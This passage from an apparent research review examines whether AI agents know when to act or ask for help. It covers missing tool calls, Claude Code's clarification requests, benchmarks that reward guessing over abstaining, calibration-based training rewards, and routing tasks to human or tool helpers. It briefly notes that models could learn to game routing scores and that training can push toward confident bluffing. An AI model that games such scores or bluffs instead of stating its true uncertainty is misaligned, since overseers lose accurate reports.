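An agent can also fail by skipping a step that would have shown it was about to make a mistake. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer-service scenarios, each with a known sequence of required tool calls, such as checking a calendar for conflicts before adding a meeting. Missing calls made up 46 to 57 percent of failures for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 36 to 40 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max.

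Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to call too few tools, while weaker ones call the wrong tools or repeat calls. Their figures don't show that stronger models are more inclined to skip steps, because they give each type of error as a share of a model's failures, and the weaker models failed more often. Multiplying the shares by the failure rates suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 left out required calls about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

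An agent might skip a calendar check because it is sure there is no conflict, because it forgot the check, or because it never realised one was necessary. Naik and colleagues recorded no estimates that could distinguish these causes, so their results reveal little about confidence.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude asks for help in real use, by analysing half a million interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

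The reasons for stopping make this weak evidence of self-knowledge. Anthropic used Claude to classify them.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

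In most of these cases, Claude needed something that only the user could provide, such as a preference or a password. The listed reasons don't include Claude thinking the task was beyond its abilities. Complex tasks involve more choices and missing details, so even an agent with no knowledge of its weaknesses would have more reason to ask questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it does.

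Some interruptions come from outside the agent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that users were interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats in its Auto-review mode. These interruptions happened after a separate classifier blocked the agent's actions, so they aren't evidence of whether the agent had doubts.

How often an agent asks for help doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks, would fail 20 of them without help, and ask for help on 20. One asks about exactly the tasks it would fail, and the other asks at random. The first succeeds at all 80 tasks it does alone, while the second fails about 16 of its 80. An observer who also knew these results could tell the two agents apart.

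But the results, like other records of actions and outcomes, wouldn't show whether the second agent lacked self-knowledge or failed to use it. The observer also can't tell whether a particular request for help was necessary, because nobody sees how the agent would have done without help.

Researchers could address both problems by asking a copy of the agent for an estimate in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the agent's own choice. They could also let another copy attempt some of the tasks the agent had asked for help with, where failure would do no harm. None of the usage records described here include such estimates or the results of such attempts.

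## Training and outside routing as ways to prevent confident failures

Attempts to prevent confident failures can also help identify their cause. If agents attempt tasks because they overestimate their chances of success, training that corrects the estimates should improve their choices. If they have good estimates but don't use them, they need training in how to choose. A routing rule outside the model can prevent failures in either case, so its success doesn't help much in identifying the cause.

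### Why training may favour going ahead

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier point that tests reward guessing when a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response on such tests, whatever a model believes about the answer. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

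Suppose two models with identical knowledge take a 100-question test. Each has high confidence in 60 answers and gets 54 of those right. On the other 40 questions, a guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. One model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with −1 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
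| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

A developer who compares models by the usual score will prefer one that guesses over one that abstains, and training on that score also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits broken code.

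Human preferences may contribute to confident failures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, so the reward models inherit this preference.

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions. A correct answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is the same threshold formula as before. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty should be 3 points. The paper gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

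Stating a penalty probably won't change models' behavior much by itself, since models mostly ignored the penalties in RiskEval and similar experiments. The proposal is more likely to work if developers also train their models to do well on the new tests.

The incentive to guess can explain why a model answers when it could abstain, but not why it works alone when it could use reliable help without penalty. Help raises the score by making a correct answer more likely, so grading by correctness should, if anything, encourage too much tool use. Li and colleagues found such overuse on tasks that required no tool. The agents in MIRROR could use tools in two of the three task formats, so the incentive to guess is at most part of the reason for their confident failures.

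### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward so that it also depends on the model's stated confidence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

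*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model therefore earns the most on average by stating its true probability of success. Its average reward is then *p*², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct. The law model from earlier, with a true probability of 0.35 and a stated confidence of 0.70, would earn an average of 0.35² − 0.35² = 0. If it stated 0.35, it would earn about 0.12.

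Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake because a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer removes this loophole with the Brier score, but not with every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.5 would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

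Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including ones on mathematics, science and obscure facts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

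| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

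The model rewarded only for correctness seems to have given nearly every answer a confidence of 100 percent. It was wrong on 37 percent of HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it were always certain. The same pattern appears on the other questions. Its average confidence before training was probably about 93 percent, so training for correctness made it better at HotpotQA but removed the little doubt it had expressed.

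That fits the worry about guessing, though the reward ignored stated confidence and so gave no incentive to report it accurately. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the calibration reward was much more effective than this prompt, giving an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The improvement on other kinds of questions is encouraging, because an agent will often face work that its training didn't cover. The AUROC also rose, which means the model's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Simple rescaling could not have achieved this. But a calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics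 instead, the AUROC on other subjects was only 0.60.

The experiment tested monitoring but not control. The model always had to answer, and the reward gave it no reason to decline, since an honest answer earns at least zero reward on average. An operator could apply a threshold to the model's stated confidence, and the better AUROC should make such a threshold more useful.

It is less certain that training would improve the model's own decisions about which tasks to decline. It should if agents act on their stated odds of success, as Barkan and colleagues argue. If stated confidence mainly reports readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, training might change the stated confidence without changing the decisions. Researchers could test this by giving a model this training and then offering it the programming contracts with several different penalties for failure.

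### Correct calculations followed by bad choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied choices where the model's knowledge appears in its written reasoning. In their main game, a model has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, which the model isn't told. The model must try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

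Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to use a standard strategy called upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB takes each button's average payout so far, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, and selects the button with the highest total. The model had to write out this calculation before each press.

The model calculated the right button in 87 percent of cases according to the paper's text, or 90 percent according to its detailed breakdown. In the breakdown, the model pressed that button in only 24 percent of those cases, and in another 64 percent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

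Gemma 2 27B clearly failed to act on a correct result, and overestimating its own ability can't explain the failure. This makes the third explanation, that an agent's estimate plays no part in its choice, more plausible. But the model's knowledge was about buttons, and the model might use an estimate of its own success more readily than the result of an algorithm it was told to follow. It is also weak by current standards.

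Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions with reinforcement learning, using the payouts as the reward. Training narrowed the gap between what both versions earned and what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. In games with ten buttons, the 2B model had tried only 40 percent of them, and training raised this by about 12 percentage points. Giving it an extra point during training for each untried button it pressed raised the share to about 70 percent. Training also raised its average score at noughts and crosses from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random.

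Training can improve models' choices, but the models still explored too little. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence for that is indirect, because they measured the gap in detail in the 27B model, which they did not train on the game. A smaller model might have earned more because it learned a better habit, without making more use of its calculations.

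Training the 2B model on examples of UCB play brought its losses close to those of UCB. Making a model try every button once before choosing freely also improved its results considerably, without any training. That rule probably helped by removing the situations in which the model chose badly, since pressing the best button so far is usually reasonable once the model has tried them all. Like outside routing, the rule can improve results without making the model better at acting on what it works out.

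Later studies have tried other training methods. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a procedure that repeatedly trains a model on the sequences of its own decisions that led to the smallest losses. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on expert play. The title refers to an "exploitation bias", which is too strong a preference for options that have already paid off. Both studies concern choices among options with unknown payouts, not a model's judgment of its own ability.

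### Training agents to ask for knowledge

Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained agents to recognise when they couldn't choose the next step themselves. They first asked an untrained agent to predict each next action in recorded task solutions. If the agent was right, the step needed no help. If it was wrong but corrected itself when prompted to think again, the step needed reflection. If it was wrong both times, the step needed outside knowledge.

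The researchers added markers for reflection and knowledge to the recorded solutions and trained the agent to produce them. They then trained it to prefer the correct versions to its own mistakes. When the agent writes the knowledge marker, a separate program finds relevant advice and adds it to the conversation. The agent never has to state a probability, because the training links a kind of situation directly to an action.

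The table compares this method with the strongest trained alternatives that Qiao and colleagues list. The scores are average rewards out of 100 in a simulated household and a simulated online shop.

| Model and setting | No outside knowledge | Knowledge at every step | Knowledge when the agent asks | Share of steps with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, household | 78 | 78 | 84 | 15% |
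| Gemma 2B, household | 72 | 76 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama 8B, shop | 64 | 62 | 67 | 17% |
| Gemma 2B, shop | 62 | 60 | 64 | 22% |

The selective agents did better in all four comparisons while using far less outside knowledge, but the differences are small. The household percentages are based on 134 tasks, of which Llama completed 113 with selective knowledge and 104 with knowledge at every step. A difference of nine tasks could easily be due to chance, though that is less likely given that all four comparisons favored the selective agents.

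The gain may also not come mainly from better timing of requests for help. When Qiao and colleagues removed one ability at a time, agents that could only reflect did better than agents that could only ask for knowledge, so the agents could correct many of their mistakes themselves.

The method transferred to some new tasks. After training on three kinds of household task, the selective agent did better on three harder kinds than the best method that used prompts alone, while agents trained by two other methods almost always failed. But both settings were simulations, and the models were small. The labels also describe what the agent couldn't do before training, so some become outdated as it improves, and it may keep asking for help it no longer needs.

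Qiao and colleagues also described the three kinds of situation to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in a prompt. In one published example, o1 requested knowledge when it only needed to reconsider, and then made a mistake. In another, R1 didn't request knowledge when it needed it. Two chosen examples don't establish how often such mistakes occur. A test of confident failure would also have to measure how often the trained agents failed without requesting knowledge, and the study's main scores don't show this.

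### What outside routing gains and costs

In Wang's MIRROR, outside routing cut the share of task parts that models did alone from 89.8 to 45.7 percent. The overall success rate rose from 42.6 to 75.3 percent, assuming the helpers solved everything they received.

The models solved 32.4 percent of all parts alone when they had no information, but 21.0 percent with routing. The other 54.3 points of the success rate with routing are parts that Wang counts as solved because the model handed them over, so the gain depends entirely on the helpers.

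Wang also calculated how much routing helps when the helpers make mistakes. In this calculation, the models succeed on 37 percent of parts when they work alone. Helpers that are right half the time raise overall success by 10.2 percentage points, and helpers that are right 80 percent of the time raise it by 25.1. The helpers Wang observed were closer to the 50 percent level. In a set of 540 handed-over parts, people were right 49.1 percent of the time and tools 52.0 percent.

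Routing can improve results even with helpers who are right only half the time, because the models did so badly on the work they handed off. Wang's figures imply that routing would break even with helpers who were right about 29 percent of the time. A model that did better in its weak domains would need better helpers. If it were right 70 percent of the time there, helpers who were right half the time would make the results worse.

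Wang reports that 38.7 percent of escalations were unnecessary because the model would have got the part right. Wang says routing prevents 1.6 failures for each unnecessary escalation, which again assumes perfect helpers. If helpers were right half the time on every kind of part, 100 escalations would correct about 31 failures and replace about 19 right answers with wrong ones. If this rate applied to the calculation above, the gain would be less than six points, but the two analyses probably cover different sets of results.

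Wang estimates that routing adds 0.28 percent to the cost and 1.75 percent to the time, or less than a fifth of a second per task. These estimates are hard to believe because about half of the tasks in the set Wang used for them go to people, and human review would normally take much longer and cost much more.

The threshold formula shows how good a helper has to be. Suppose the helper is right with probability *h* and charges *c*, and that success and failure are worth *g* and −*l* whoever does the work. The agent should hand over a task when its own probability of success is below

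*h* − *c*/(*g* + *l*).

With payoffs of +1 and −1 and a helper who charges 0.20, the threshold is 0.9, as before, if the helper is always right, and 0.4 if the helper is right half the time. MIRROR's main rule doesn't account for the helper's accuracy or price. It defines weak domains relative to the model's own median, so it sends away about half of the domains even if the model is excellent in all of them. A cut-off based on the helpers' accuracy and price would send away less work as the model improved.

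### Comparing domain routing with confidence thresholds

Another option is to hand over individual tasks whenever the model's confidence is low. Wang compared several such rules with domain routing by applying them to the results from the no-information condition. The table shows the averages for all sixteen models. The value for no routing is calculated from the published reductions.

| Rule | Parts handed over | Weak-domain parts failed alone |
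|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 63% |
| Domain routing | 48.4% | 0% |
| Confidence threshold | 48.4% | 31.7% |
| Estimated agreement between repeated answers | 48.4% | 32.3% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 48.4% | 30.2% |
| Threshold chosen to meet a strict error target | 93.8% | 1.6% |

Domain routing is guaranteed to score zero in the last column because it hands over every part that column counts, so it looks far better there. A confidence threshold also hands over strong-domain parts that look likely to fail, but the column doesn't count the failures this prevents.

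Even a rule that identified failures perfectly could score worse than domain routing by this measure. Suppose a model would fail on 65 of 100 weak-domain parts and 40 of 100 strong-domain parts, and each rule can hand over 100 parts. Domain routing hands over all the weak-domain parts and leaves 40 failures, all in the strong domain. A perfect threshold hands over 100 of the 105 failures and leaves five. If those five are in the weak domain, the threshold scores 5 percent and domain routing scores zero, even though domain routing leaves eight times as many failures.

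The confidence signals were also almost useless for choosing which parts to hand over. Handing over a random 48.4 percent of parts would cut weak-domain failures by 48.4 percent, and the three confidence rules with the same budget cut them by only 49 to 52 percent. A fair comparison might still favour domain routing over these rules, but we would learn little from it about thresholds that use a better signal, such as the confidence of a model trained with a calibration reward.

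A fair comparison would count every remaining failure in both strong and weak domains, including the helpers' mistakes. It would also count the right answers lost through unnecessary escalation, and the time and money spent on help. Each rule should have the same helpers and the same budget, and researchers should set its cut-offs on separate questions. They could then report the average payoff for several budgets and several penalties for failure, because the best rule may depend on both.

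### Easy and hard tasks in the same domain

Domain routing loses the most accuracy when a domain contains both easy and hard tasks. Suppose the arithmetic and law model gets 100 tasks in each subject. In law, it gets 27 of 30 easy tasks and 8 of 70 hard ones right, which is its usual 35 percent. In arithmetic, it gets 76 of 80 easy tasks and 4 of 20 hard ones right, or 80 percent. A helper is right half the time on both easy and hard tasks in each subject.

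| Rule | Tasks handed over | Correct in law | Correct in arithmetic | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does everything | 0 | 35 | 80 | 115 |
| Hand over all law tasks | 100 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Hand over all hard tasks | 90 | 62 | 86 | 148 |

Handing over the hard tasks gives more correct answers with less help than domain routing does. The model keeps the easy law tasks, which it does well, and hands over the hard arithmetic tasks, which it would keep under domain routing. Its failures on those arithmetic tasks would be confident failures in the ordinary sense, although they would not count towards MIRROR's rate.

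This advantage depends on telling easy tasks from hard ones. If the rule put one task in five in the wrong group, the total would fall from 148 to about 132, barely better than domain routing, and with more mistakes domain routing would do better. Domain routing needs only an average measured in advance, which is easier to get right than a judgement about each task. Many models are poor at telling easy tasks from hard ones within a subject, so this is a serious argument for domain routing.

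A system that routes by domain also has to identify each task's domain. MIRROR's tasks come with domain labels, but a real request may mix several subjects or embed one inside another. Wang also warns that if developers used the scores for routing, models could learn to game them.

An operator could use both kinds of information, for example by requiring higher confidence in domains where the model has a poor record. It could also route by subjects narrower than a domain. MIRROR divides its eight domains into 40 subcategories, with about 125 questions in each if they are evenly spread. At that size, a measured accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 2 points for a whole domain. Wang's data also label each part of a task as easy, medium or hard, so researchers could compare routing by domain, subcategory and difficulty without running the models again.
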